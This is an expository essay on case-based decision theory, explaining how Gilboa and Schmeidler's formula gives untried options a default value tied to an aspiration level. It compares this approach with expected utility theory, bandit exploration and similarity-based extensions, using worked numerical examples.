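# Case-based decision theory and the value of options an agent has never tried

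## Why a choice rule must put a value on untried options

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a theory of choice under uncertainty in which an agent rates an option by adding up the results it gave in past cases, with more weight on cases that resemble the current problem. A case consists of a problem, the option someone chose in it, and the result. The agent's memory can include cases it heard of from others. Some options appear in no remembered case. The agent has no results to add up for these untried options, but it must still rank them against the rest. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all faced this problem and have dealt with it in very different ways.

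### Two drugs with a record and one without

Suppose a doctor treats migraine with two drugs. The first relieved the headache in 12 of the 20 patients who took it, and the second in 8 of 20. A third drug becomes available, but the doctor has no results for it, either from patients or from trials. The doctor wants to give the next patient the best chance of relief, and estimates from the records that this chance is about 0.6 with the first drug and about 0.4 with the second.

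Any ranking of all three drugs has to place the third somewhere. A doctor who ranks it first treats it as worth more than 0.6, and one who ranks it last treats it as worth less than 0.4. A doctor who keeps prescribing the first drug without considering the third acts as though the third were worth at most 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the theorem behind this step. If an agent can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and its comparisons never run in a circle, then some assignment of numbers to the options reproduces its ranking.

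Such numbers show only the order of preference. Placing the new drug on the same scale as the other two requires a further comparison. Frank Ramsey proposed a method for this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed it. The method is to find the probability p at which the doctor would be indifferent between the new drug and a drug known to bring relief with probability p. If p is 0.5, the new drug is worth 0.5 to this doctor, whether or not the doctor ever thought of it in those terms.

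A sceptic may object that the doctor need not have a view about the third drug, and this seems right as a claim about the doctor's judgements. Many philosophers would agree, since they hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require one about every pair of options. But the doctor still has to prescribe something, and many economists take preference to be only a disposition to choose. On that reading, the ranking is complete automatically. The sceptic's objection has much less force against a choice rule, which has to return an option every time someone applies it.

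However, a single prescription gives only a bound on the value. A doctor who prescribes the third drug may do so partly to find out how well it works, so the value at issue is that of choosing the option now, which can include what the agent would learn from it.

Occasional random choices do not avoid the problem either. The ε-greedy rule, a common machine learning method that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, picks a random option with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. The random picks will eventually reach the third drug, but the rule compares estimates in all the other rounds, so the programmer has to give it an estimate for that drug from the start. An estimate of zero is pessimistic if every payoff is positive and optimistic if every payoff is a loss.

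### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

The third drug is an untried option in a familiar problem, because the doctor has seen many cases of migraine but has never used this drug. An agent can also face other kinds of novelty, and a rule that handles one kind may not handle another.

Suppose the doctor is considering the first drug, with its 20 results, for a six-year-old, and all 20 earlier patients were adults. This is a familiar option in a new problem. The doctor remembers how the drug worked in adults, but must decide how much those results count for a child. If they hardly count at all, the doctor knows little more about how the first drug will work for this patient than about how the new one will.

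An agent can assign a value to an option it has never tried, but not to one it has never conceived of, though it can suspect that its list of options is too short. Similarly, a doctor cannot weigh the possibility that a migraine drug will destroy the sense of smell until someone suspects that it might. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø, models this kind of growing awareness and distinguishes the discovery of new outcomes, new options, and new links between known options and outcomes.

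Whether an agent faces an untried option or a new problem depends partly on how the situation is described. A doctor who has never given the first drug to a child can treat "give the first drug to a child" as an untried option, or treat the child as a new problem and the drug as an option already tried. Gilboa and Schmeidler note in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* that an analyst can sometimes redescribe one as the other, though the resulting model is often unnatural. Redescription doesn't help with anything nobody has imagined.

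### The omelet and the nanny

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, does not treat untried options differently from others, and its best-known illustration shows why. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) imagines a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The cook has three options. The sixth egg may be good or rotten, and Savage calls these two possibilities states.

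| Option | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The cook gives each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and each state a probability. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, with the probabilities as weights:

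EU(option) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the option in that state)

The theory recommends the option with the highest total. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes, gives numbers for the first two options. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the bowl is worth 5 if it is good and −1 if it is rotten, while using a second dish is worth 4 if it is good and 3 if it is rotten. The total for the bowl is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8, and the total for the second dish is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The two options tie, so the cook should use the bowl if the probability that the egg is good is above 0.8 and the second dish if it is below 0.8.

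The notes leave out Savage's third option, which is to throw the egg away. In these numbers an extra dish to wash lowers the value of an outcome by 1, so a five-egg omelet with no extra dish should be worth about 4. Throwing the egg away would then beat both alternatives unless the cook's dislike of wasting a good egg takes off more than a quarter of a point. An option missing from the calculation can never rank first, so this is another way a procedure can rank an option that no one has considered.

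A cook who has never used a saucer can still value using one, because the calculation needs only the outcome in each state, which the table gives. In Savage's theory, an option is such a row, an assignment of an outcome to every state. Savage foresaw the complaint that people may not know what their options would lead to. The cook may be unsure, for example, whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage replied that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no answer to that question, and thought this solution was fully general. It would also cover the third drug. The states would include every rate at which the drug might work, and the agent would attach a probability to each and take the average.

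Savage recognized that a person who followed the principle of looking before one leaps to its logical end would have to choose one plan for a whole life in light of every possible state of the world, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complex to plan this way. People have to confine themselves to what Savage called small worlds, which are simplified problems with few enough states to handle. Savage admitted to having no criteria for selecting them.

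Gilboa and Schmeidler raise this point with their own example of a couple who must hire a nanny. A candidate may turn out to be negligent or dishonest. On reflection, the couple realise that a candidate may also be good with the child but bad at housework, or excellent at everything but leave within a month. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that the outcomes are hard to list, and that a state would have to specify how every candidate would perform in every respect. Five candidates and four yes-or-no qualities already give 2 to the power of 20 states, a little over a million, and the couple would need a probability for each, which the problem doesn't provide.

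On this account, the couple would sensibly ask for references instead. Each letter describes a case from another employer's experience, and the couple give it more weight the closer that employer's situation was to theirs. Looking after a newborn, for example, is not quite the same job as looking after a two-year-old. A candidate without references is the untried option.

The couple could skip the million states and guess, for each candidate, how likely a good or a bad year would be. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that this may be easier, but argue that it supports their case. If people guess directly, they aren't using the states, so Savage's derivation of probabilities from choices over states cannot justify the guesses. That seems correct as a point about foundations, but it leaves open whether rough guesses serve the couple better or worse than references do. An agent with no references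 to read may have little to rely on except guesses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler use the two examples to divide decision problems into three kinds, refining an older distinction by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the problem comes with probabilities, as at a roulette wheel. Under uncertainty, the states are obvious or easy to construct but the probabilities are missing, as they are for Savage's cook before the figure of 0.8 is supplied. Under structural ignorance, the states are neither obvious nor easy for the agent to construct, as in the nanny problem. They recommend expected utility for risk, and for uncertainty certain generalisations of it that don't require a single set of probabilities. They offer case-based choice as a viable alternative under structural ignorance, intended to complement expected utility rather than replace it.

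An agent can change how much it relies on theories and on past cases as it learns. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, in *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty*, later modelled an agent that reasons from both. When an event occurs that none of its theories predicted, the agent gives more weight to the cases.

### When the choice comes round again

So far the doctor has had one patient to treat. When there are many, trying the third drug has a further benefit, because the result may improve every later prescription. The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version, described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins 2019), an agent has a fixed set of options and a fixed number of rounds. In each round it picks one option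 and receives a payoff drawn from that option's distribution, which it does not know. It does not learn what the other options would have yielded, so an agent that always picks the first option will never find out whether the second is better.

An agent explores when it chooses an option partly to learn what it yields, and exploits when it chooses whatever looks best on present information. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the difficulty as balancing staying with the option that gave the highest payoffs in the past against exploring others that might give higher payoffs later. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent has observed into a choice. Regret is the payoff a policy loses compared with a stated standard, usually the best single option.

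Suppose the third drug in the doctor's case relieves 75 per cent of patients. A doctor who never tries it has a regret of 0.15 relieved headaches per patient, or 30 over the next 200. If the drug instead relieves 30 per cent, a trial on ten patients loses three relieved headaches, after which the doctor can drop it. With 200 patients ahead, that loss looks small next to the possible gain, although ten patients will not always point to the better drug. With twelve patients ahead, the doctor could gain at most 1.8 relieved headaches and could lose three. The value of an untried option therefore depends on how long the agent will be able to use what it learns.

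Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns a policy from the rewards it receives as it acts. Bandits are a simple special case in which the agent's choices affect what it earns and what it knows but do not change its surroundings. In the general problem, a choice also changes the situation in which the agent chooses next. Some situations are absorbing, which *Reinforcement Learning* defines as situations that the agent never leaves and in which it earns nothing more.

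### The answers on offer

Six answers to the doctor's question have serious support, and they give the third drug quite different values.

- A fixed default: the drug gets the doctor's aspiration level, the payoff above which a result counts as satisfactory. This is the case-based answer. At a level of 0.5 the doctor stays with the first drug; at 0.7 both old drugs disappoint and the doctor tries the third.
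- Resemblance: the drug inherits its value from the records of similar drugs.
- Prior probabilities: the doctor spreads probability over the rates at which the drug might work and takes the average, which is 0.5 if every rate is equally likely.
- Optimism: with no evidence against it, the drug counts as close to the best it could be, so it gets a trial.
- Pessimism: the drug counts as close to the worst it could be, so it stays on the shelf.
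- A mentor: the doctor asks a specialist, or keeps to what the specialist is known to prescribe.

No theorem shows that one of these rules is best for every purpose. Much of the disagreement is about three questions, the first of which is how people actually choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler meant their theory partly as a description of human decisions, and that description has to be tested against what people do when one of their options is new to them. The optimistic rule is mostly advice for designers of learning programs, so evidence that people don't follow it would not refute it.

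A second question is whether mistakes can be undone, because optimism and pessimism about untried options differ most when they can't. The calculation for the ten-patient trial was based on the assumption that a bad drug would only leave a few headaches untreated. If the drug might kill, the loss does not shrink as the number of later patients grows, and the case for trying it once looks very different.

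The remaining question is whether an agent can tell that something is new. All six answers assume that the doctor has noticed the gap in the record. A doctor who treats the six-year-old as just another migraine patient will apply the adult figure of 0.6 and never use the value assigned to unfamiliar options.

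## Case-based decision theory gives an untried option a fixed default value

Case-based decision theory starts from David Hume's 1748 claim that all arguments from experience rest on similarity: "From causes which appear similar we expect similar effects." Gilboa and Schmeidler take this as a description of how people mostly reason. In a new situation, people look for similar past ones and expect things to turn out much as they did before.

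Computer scientists had built programs on this idea before economists took it up. A case-based program handles a new problem by finding a similar one among its stored cases and adapting the old solution. Aamodt and Plaza surveyed the field in *Case-Based Reasoning*. It began in the United States and had by then become very active in Europe. Gilboa and Schmeidler borrowed the name from this work, although they thought their theory had little in common with these programs beyond Hume's idea. They knew of formal models of similarity and much research on reasoning by analogy, but of no formal theory of choice explicitly based on judgements of similarity.

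### The rule and its empty sum

A case is a triple (q, a, r), meaning that in problem q someone chose option a and got result r. The agent's memory is a set M of cases. Since a full description of a problem includes who faced it and when, no problem occurs twice in memory. The doctor's 20 patients on the first migraine drug therefore count as 20 separate problems, though the doctor may regard them as practically identical.

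Two functions turn memory into a ranking. The similarity function s(p, q) is a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant the past problem q is to the present problem p. The utility function u(r) is positive for results the agent would like to repeat and negative for results it would rather avoid. The value of option a in problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

where the sum runs over the cases in M in which someone chose a. The agent picks an option with the highest value. If memory contains no case of a, there is nothing to add up, and Gilboa and Schmeidler follow the usual convention that an empty sum is zero. Zero is therefore the default value of every untried option.

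One of Gilboa and Schmeidler's examples is the American president's decision in the 1990s on whether to intervene in Bosnia. Supporters of intervention cited the Gulf War, which they counted as a success, and opponents cited Vietnam. Suppose an adviser gives the Gulf War a utility of 6 and Vietnam a utility of −8, and rates the similarity of each to Bosnia at 0.5. Sending troops is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, which is less than the default value of 0 for any option the adviser has never known anyone to try. If the adviser raises the Gulf War's similarity to 0.8, sending troops is worth 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 and beats the untried option, even though the adviser has learned nothing new about that option.

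"Similarity" here depends on whether the agent recalls a past case, as well as on how alike the agent judges the situations to be. A voter might agree, if asked, that the Korean War resembled the situation in Bosnia, but never think of it unprompted. Gilboa and Schmeidler would describe this voter as giving the Korean War a similarity of zero, because a past case affects a choice only if the agent recalls it. Hüllermeier, in *Case-Based Decision Making*, notes that the weights could equally be called measures of relevance, and that the axioms do not require similarity to be the same in both directions. The formula gives the same value, zero, to an option the agent never tried and to one whose whole record the agent has forgotten or thinks irrelevant.

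### Why the zero point matters

In expected utility theory, the zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary. The probabilities of the states add up to 1, so adding 10 to every utility adds 10 to the expected utility of every option. For Savage's cook, the bowl and the second dish would each have an expected utility of 13.8 instead of 3.8, and the cook would still be indifferent between them.

The similarities in the case-based formula can add up to any total. Adding a constant c to every utility raises an option's value by c times the total similarity of the cases behind it, so an option with a long and relevant record gains a lot, while an untried option gains nothing. Subtracting a constant lowers the value of much-used options the most, so untried options can move up the ranking even though their own value doesn't change.

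The zero on the utility scale therefore affects what the agent does, and Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret it as the agent's aspiration level. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, define this level by behaviour, as the utility beyond which the agent does not appear to experiment with new options. To show it explicitly, they measure utility on a scale with any convenient zero and subtract the aspiration level H from each result:

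U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × [u(r) − H]

A result above H now counts in favour of the option that produced it, a result below H counts against it, and a result of exactly H adds nothing. An untried option therefore gets the same value as one that has produced exactly H every time, whether it was tried once or a hundred times.

Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate the effect with two options. Option A has yielded 1 on each of ten occasions, and option B has yielded 4 on each of two. All the past problems are equally similar to the present one, so every similarity can be set to 1. The table adds to their example an untried option, C, and a third aspiration level.

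| Aspiration level H | A (paid 1, ten times) | B (paid 4, twice) | C (untried) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | A |
| 2 | −10 | 4 | 0 | B |
| 5 | −40 | −2 | 0 | C |

A is worth 10 × (1 − H) and B is worth 2 × (4 − H). The agent therefore chooses A when H is below 0.25, B when H is between 0.25 and 4, and C when H is above 4. At H = 2, C ranks second, so if B became unavailable, the agent would choose C, which it has never tried, over A, which yielded 1 all ten times.

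The agent switches to C when the aspiration level H rises above 4, because 4 is the highest average payoff among the options it has tried. An option's value is positive exactly when its average past payoff, weighted by similarity, is above H. The agent therefore tries something new when every familiar option averages less than H, and stays with a familiar option when at least one averages more. The doctor's first drug relieved 12 of 20 patients, so the doctor switches when the aspiration level rises above 0.6.

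The amount of evidence does not affect this. At an aspiration level of 0.5, a drug that has relieved one patient out of one has a value of 0.5, which is enough to keep the agent from trying the third drug. A record of 100 out of 100 would have the same effect. Someone trying to find out which drug is best would treat those two records very differently.

The formula also leaves out the number of future patients. It gives the same result whether the doctor will treat 12 more people or 200, although the case for a trial is much stronger with 200. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept this. They describe case-based agents as choosing what looks best in the short run, and as using whatever information they happen to acquire instead of experimenting deliberately. Their defence is that in novel situations the knowledge gained from an experiment may be obsolete before anyone can use it. This seems reasonable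 for a government in a crisis that will never recur in the same form, but much less so for a doctor who has many more migraine patients to treat.

### Satisficing, habit and variety

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same problem, with three options that always pay 3, 6 and 9. The agent does not know these payoffs, and its aspiration level is 5. All three options start with a value of zero, so it picks one arbitrarily. If it picks the option that pays 3, that option's value falls to −2 and the agent tries another. If it then picks the option that pays 6, that option's value rises by 1 each time the agent chooses it, while the untried option stays at zero. The agent therefore never discovers the option that pays 9. If it had started with that option, it would have stayed with it, so luck determines which of the two satisfactory options it ends up with.

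Herbert Simon called this kind of behaviour satisficing, which means staying with an option that is good enough without looking for a better one. Many theories of satisficing assume a threshold. In the 1995 paper, the threshold follows from the formula, which adds up past results and so needs a zero point.

Low aspirations also produce habits. With H at 0 in the example of A, B and C, A scores 10 and B scores 8. The agent chooses A again, which raises A's score to 11, and then to 12. It never chooses B again, even though B yields four times as much each time and the agent has two cases in memory that show this.

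High aspirations produce the opposite pattern. If the agent with payoffs of 3, 6 and 9 has an aspiration level of 10, the options fall short by 7, 4 and 1. The agent tries all three, because an untried option has a value of zero and a tried one has a negative value. After that, it always chooses whichever option has the smallest total shortfall so far. Over 39 rounds it will choose the three options about 4, 7 and 28 times, because those counts give each option the same total shortfall of 28. Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2020), in *Case-Based Decision Theory: From the Choice of Actions to Reasoning about Theories*, report Gilboa and Pazgal's general result that when no option reaches the aspiration level, the agent chooses each one with a frequency inversely proportional to its shortfall.

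This is an inefficient way to earn payoffs, because the agent has found the option that yields 9 but more than a quarter of the time chooses options it has every reason to think are worse. It averages about 7.8 a round, still more than the 6 that the easily satisfied agent may settle for.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second interpretation, under which none of this need be a mistake. Memory may shape what the agent wants as well as what it knows. A music lover who is satisfied with both Beethoven and Mahler may still alternate between them, because hearing one lowers the desire to hear it again. On this interpretation, U is the agent's present desire for an option, and u is the amount by which each experience changes that desire. Gilboa and Pazgal use this idea, together with some inertia, to explain why shoppers switch brands. A default value of zero for a brand the shopper has never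 bought then means that familiarity has not yet made the brand more or less attractive, and is not an estimate of its quality.

The habits and the restlessness both depend on a fixed aspiration level, and Gilboa and Schmeidler also studied agents whose aspirations change with experience.

### What the axioms require

The 1995 paper supports this formula with axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences that someone could in principle check by observing the agent's choices. It proves that an agent who meets these conditions ranks options as the formula does, even if the agent has never thought about similarity.

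Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, explain that the earlier system identifies each option with a record of the results it gave in the problems where someone chose it. No two records cover the same problem, because each past problem had only one choice. The axioms require the agent to be able to rank any two such records, and not to think less of a record because one of its results improves. They also require the agent's preferences to be continuous, so that very small changes in payoffs cannot reverse a clear preference.

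The most demanding condition is separability. If the agent prefers record A to record B, and record C to record D, it must also prefer A and C combined to B and D combined. Hüllermeier attributes the additive form of the rule mainly to this axiom. If preferences always combine in this way, each case must contribute independently of the others, and the agent can be described as adding up the contributions.

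The theorem gives a similarity function that is unique up to the choice of unit, so we can infer from an agent's choices how much each past problem counts relative to the others. For example, suppose the doctor is indifferent between two drugs. One gave a good result in a single patient much like the present one, and the other gave the same result in four patients of another kind. Each of those four cases must then count a quarter as much as the single one. Gilboa and Schmeidler compare the mathematics to Bruno de Finetti's derivation of subjective probabilities from preferences, with similarity in place of probability.

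Their 1997 axioms, like de Finetti's, assume that payoffs are already measured in units of utility. *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) removes this assumption and derives utility and similarity together. The agent needs only its actual history to make a choice, but that history is a single sequence of cases, which is too little for an observer to determine both functions. The observer must also know what the agent would choose if the same past choices had led to different results.

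The later axioms are easier to judge than those of 1995. One of them, the combination axiom, applies to separate bodies of evidence. If two sets of references each favour a candidate over a rival, then both sets together must favour the same candidate. Eichberger and Guerdjikova point out that ordinary hypothesis testing violates this intuitive rule, because two samples may each be too small to reject a hypothesis even though the pooled sample is large enough.

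Another of the later axioms requires that enough good cases can outweigh any bad one. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a voter who will never support a candidate convicted of embezzlement, however many good deeds the candidate has done. The axiom excludes this voter. It would also exclude a doctor who thinks no number of relieved headaches can make up for one death, though many people would consider that doctor sensible.

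None of this gives much independent support to the default of zero. An axiom in the 1997 paper states that if every result in memory is neutral, neither pleasing nor disappointing, then the agent is indifferent among all its options. This fixes the meaning of the aspiration level, as the payoff at which experience gives no reason to prefer one option to another. It does not show that an agent ought to be indifferent among options it knows nothing about. Eichberger and Guerdjikova note that the basic theory assumes this implicitly, and that Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped the assumption in 2010. The revised formula adds a constant w(a) for each option:

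U(a) = w(a) + Σ (support for a from each case in memory)

Under the revision, an untried option is worth w(a), which can differ from one option to the next. The revision was meant for choices among scientific theories, where a person may lean towards one theory before seeing any data, but it could apply equally well to drugs. The drawback is that someone has to say where the separate constants come from, and the cases in memory cannot supply them.

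### Averaging instead of adding

Many readers will object that the agent in the first row of the table chooses A, which pays 1, over B, which pays 4, only because A has been around longer. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a variant that removes this effect. It divides each option's sum by the total similarity of the cases behind it:

V(a) = Σ s(p, q) × [u(r) − H] / Σ s(p, q)

An untried option still gets zero. A is now worth 1 − H and B is worth 4 − H, so B beats A at every aspiration level H. The weights for each tried option now add up to 1, so a change in H shifts the value of every tried option by the same amount. The aspiration level therefore affects only how tried options compare with untried ones.

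The two versions always agree on that comparison, because dividing a sum by a positive number cannot change its sign. Under either rule, the agent chooses C only when H is above 4. Averaging instead of adding can change how the agent ranks familiar options, but it doesn't make the agent more or less willing to try new ones.

Averaging also has a defect when the past cases are barely relevant. Suppose the doctor, with an aspiration level of 0.5, has heard of a drug that relieved one patient with a quite different kind of headache, and rates the similarity of that case at 0.01. The drug's average is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The first drug, with 12 successes in 20 close matches, averages only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so under this rule the doctor should prescribe the drug with one remote success. If the doctor then decides that the remote case has no relevance at all, that drug's value drops abruptly from 0.5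 to 0. Adding avoids both problems, because the remote success contributes only 0.005, against 2 for the first drug, and its contribution falls smoothly to 0 as the similarity shrinks. Hüllermeier also criticizes averaging for rating an option very highly in some cases where the agent knows it only from situations hardly like the present one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard both rules as rough approximations. They find averaging more plausible when an agent repeatedly meets very similar problems, and less convincing when the agent remembers only remotely related ones. They keep the sum as their primary formula, partly because it leads to the best option in the long run if aspirations adjust in the right way. They also admit that the sum seems inappropriate for repeated problems with a constant aspiration level, which describes the example with A and B.

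### Hypothetical cases

In expected utility theory, the cook has to say what would happen if the egg were rotten and went into the bowl, even if this has never happened. Gilboa and Schmeidler see it as a main feature of their theory that the agent needs only cases that actually happened, and no such hypothetical reasoning. Learning also differs, because an expected utility agent starts with a complete list of possible states and rules some of them out, while a case-based agent starts with no cases and adds them.

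A fixed default value makes the theory less demanding, but it also seems to leave the agent unable to think about anything it has not tried. In an example of this difficulty from Gilboa and Schmeidler, Jane can drive to the airport on road A or road B. She takes road A, arrives on time, and learns on the way that road B is closed for construction. A week later she has to make the same trip, and road B is still closed. She should obviously take road A again.

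The formula does not guarantee this if Jane is hard to please. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10 to her, arriving very late is worth 2, and her aspiration level is 12. If we treat the two trips as fully similar, road A has a value of 10 − 12 = −2. Road B, which she has never taken, has a value of 0, so she chooses the road with the roadworks.

Gilboa and Schmeidler respond by letting memory include hypothetical cases. Jane can reason that if she had taken road B last week, she would have arrived very late. She stores this as a case with a payoff of 2, and road B's value falls to 2 − 12 = −10. Road A now has the higher value at every aspiration level, because each road has one case and road A's has the better result. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that anything an agent knows or concludes can enter the theory in this form if it bears on the decision.

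Hypothetical cases resolve the example and answer the charge that a case-based agent cannot reason about what it did not do. But most of the reasoning now happens outside the theory. Before Jane can store the case, she has to work out how late she would have been, and the formula doesn't help her do that. The theory also has no rule for which hypothetical cases an agent will construct. An economist who can add them freely after the fact could explain almost any choice, so the theory is much easier to test when memory contains only cases that someone actually experienced or reported.

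Hypothetical cases also reduce the number of options that get the default value. Once Jane has imagined taking road B, that option no longer defaults to zero. The default applies only when the agent has no results, no reports from other people and no basis for imagining the outcome, which is true of few real options. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that the default alone is not very plausible in many ordinary situations, since a shopper will usually judge a new product by others from the same producer.

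### Which problems the theory is for

Gilboa and Schmeidler say their theory is just as idealised as its rivals. They claim only that it describes certain decisions more naturally, chiefly those made under structural ignorance, where there is no obvious list of states.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also sort decisions by familiarity. Stopping at a red light is so routine that people follow a rule and hardly notice they are deciding. Buying insurance takes some thought, but it is familiar enough that people can list the relevant states and perhaps assign them probabilities, so expected utility theory may describe their reasoning well. Whether to get married, or to invest in a politically unstable country, is unfamiliar enough that people have to draw on whatever comparable cases they can recall. Gilboa and Schmeidler think their theory describes these unfamiliar decisions more accurately than expected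 utility theory does.

This limit on scope answers some of the objections. The agent that keeps choosing A while B yields four times as much looks foolish, but it faces the same simple problem every time, and Gilboa and Schmeidler say they did not design the theory for such situations. The agent would also probably fail the test of rationality in their book, under which a choice is rational for a person who would not regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision that contained no new information. Most people who saw the records of A and B side by side would regret having stayed with A. The test is harder to apply to the decision to marry, because nobody has an analysis good enough to make the person regret relying on cases.

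The default value matters most in unfamiliar problems, because most of their options are untried. A person who has never married and is considering it has no marriage of their own to judge by, but they can draw on the marriages of parents and friends. If those seem relevant, marriage is worth the sum of their results. If none seems relevant, marriage gets the default of zero, and the formula ranks it above staying single only if single life has, on average, fallen short of the person's aspiration level.

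## Judging an untried option by the options it resembles

Suppose Ann is choosing between two flats. The first is in a neighbourhood where she once lived in a different flat, and the second is in a neighbourhood she doesn't know. She has never rented either flat, so the basic case-based formula gives both the default value of zero and leaves her indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler raise this example against their own theory because they think Ann's experience of the neighbourhood is bound to affect her view of the first flat.

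The difficulty is greater when options lie on a continuous scale. A homeowner can offer a house at any price but will have tried only a few. Almost every offer is then an untried option with a value of zero, even though the response to an offer at 300,000 is evidence about the likely response to one at 301,000.

### Comparing pairs of problem and option

Gilboa and Schmeidler repaired the theory in 1997 by letting every result in memory count towards every option. With the aspiration level H written out, the value of option a in the present problem p becomes

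U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × [u(r) − H]

where the sum runs over all cases (q, b, r) in memory. The similarity function now compares two pairs, and measures how relevant choosing b in problem q is to choosing a in problem p. The 1995 formula is the special case in which this number is zero whenever a and b are different options.

Multiplying one number for how alike the problems are by another for how alike the options are would be a simpler repair, but it fails in an example from Gilboa and Schmeidler. Driving on the left in New York is more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left in London, since both mean driving into oncoming traffic. With multiplication, driving on the left in New York would always come out closer to driving on the left in London, because the side of the road is the same. Similarly, buying when the price is low may be more like selling when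 the price is high than like selling when it is low.

Comparing pairs can still be too coarse. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's book, John has often bought soft drinks from vending machines and now finds one that sells sandwiches. He expects a sandwich to drop out when he presses the button, though he has never seen a machine produce one. The formula above can't express this because it uses only results John has had. The book therefore offers another version that compares whole cases, including their results, and considers every result the agent can imagine.

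Comparing whole cases also allows some results to be more informative than others. A seller who fails to find a buyer at $10 can safely conclude that $12 would have failed too, but a sale at $10 is much weaker evidence about what would happen at $12. But the agent then has to know how much it would like results it has never experienced, which the original theory didn't require.

### Five axioms

The 1995 axioms treated each option as a record of its own results. That no longer works if the result of any option can affect the value of any other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep the past problems and choices fixed and ask how the agent would rank its present options under each possible set of results, or history. The 1997 paper places five conditions on these rankings.

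Order and continuity are much as in 1995, except that the agent must now have a complete ranking without cycles under every history. Additivity requires that if the agent favours option a over option b under each of two histories, it also favours a under the history formed by adding their results case by case. Neutrality requires that the agent be indifferent among all its options when every result is exactly at the aspiration level. Diversity requires that for any four options, and any order of them, some history would make the agent rank them strictly in that order.

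An agent whose rankings meet all five conditions ranks its options as the formula does, for some similarity function. With at least four options, the similarity numbers are unique except for the choice of unit and, for each past case, a constant that can be added to every option's similarity to that case without changing any ranking. Choices therefore reveal how much more one option resembles a past case than another does, but not how much either resembles it in absolute terms. When we say that an option is unrelated to everything in memory and so worth exactly zero, the zero is partly our convention, because only the option's position relative to the others is observable.

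The theory needs an aspiration level, a neutral payoff at which resemblance stops mattering, because options differ in how closely they resemble the past as a whole. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that if all past results had been equally good, the agent would prefer the option most similar to what it had done before. If they had all been equally bad, it would prefer the least similar option. The agent switches between these preferences at the aspiration level.

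Gilboa and Schmeidler describe diversity as a technical requirement, but it excludes some ordinary agents. A shareholder may sometimes prefer selling 100 shares to selling 300, and sometimes the reverse, but always rank selling 200 in between. Such a shareholder violates the axiom if there are at least four options. Someone choosing among prices would often violate it too, and prices were part of the reason for the repair. The formula can still describe these agents, though the theorem doesn't cover them.

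### When two bodies of evidence don't add up

Additivity is the more serious restriction, and Gilboa and Schmeidler do not present it as a requirement of rationality. An example from their book shows how a sensible person might violate it. Mary has owned six cars and is choosing between two she has never owned, a blue car of make 1 and a green car of make 2. The table gives three possible histories, with 0 as her aspiration level.

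| History | Red, make 3 | Red, make 4 | White, make 3 | White, make 4 | Green, make 1 | Blue, make 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first history, the red and white cars suggest that make matters and colour doesn't. Mary's car of make 1 was good, so she prefers the blue car of make 1. In the second history, colour seems to matter and make doesn't. Her blue car was good, so she again prefers the blue car of make 1. Additivity then requires the same preference under the summed history. But the summed history gives her no reason to think that either colour or make matters more. Since her green and blue cars were also both neutral, she should be indifferent.

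The axiom fails here because Mary learns from her cases both which cars were good and which features make one car a useful guide to another. The 1997 formula allows only for the first kind of learning, since similarity in it stays the same whatever the results were.

### What relatives do to an untried option

The revised formula changes the earlier example, in which option A had yielded 1 ten times, B had yielded 4 twice, and nobody had tried C. Suppose that C is half as similar to B as B is to itself, and that A resembles neither B nor C. C is then worth 0.5 × 2 × (4 − H), or 4 − H. The table adds a second untried option, D, that resembles nothing in memory.

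| Aspiration level H | A | B | C (untried, resembles B) | D (untried, unrelated) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 2 | −10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 5 | −40 | −2 | −1 | 0 | D |

Resemblance to B raises C's value when B's results are above the aspiration level and lowers it when they are below. At H = 0, C is worth 4 and ranks above D. At H = 5, C is worth −1, and the agent prefers D, the option it knows nothing about. If D were unavailable, the agent would still choose C over B, because only half of B's negative value carries over to C.

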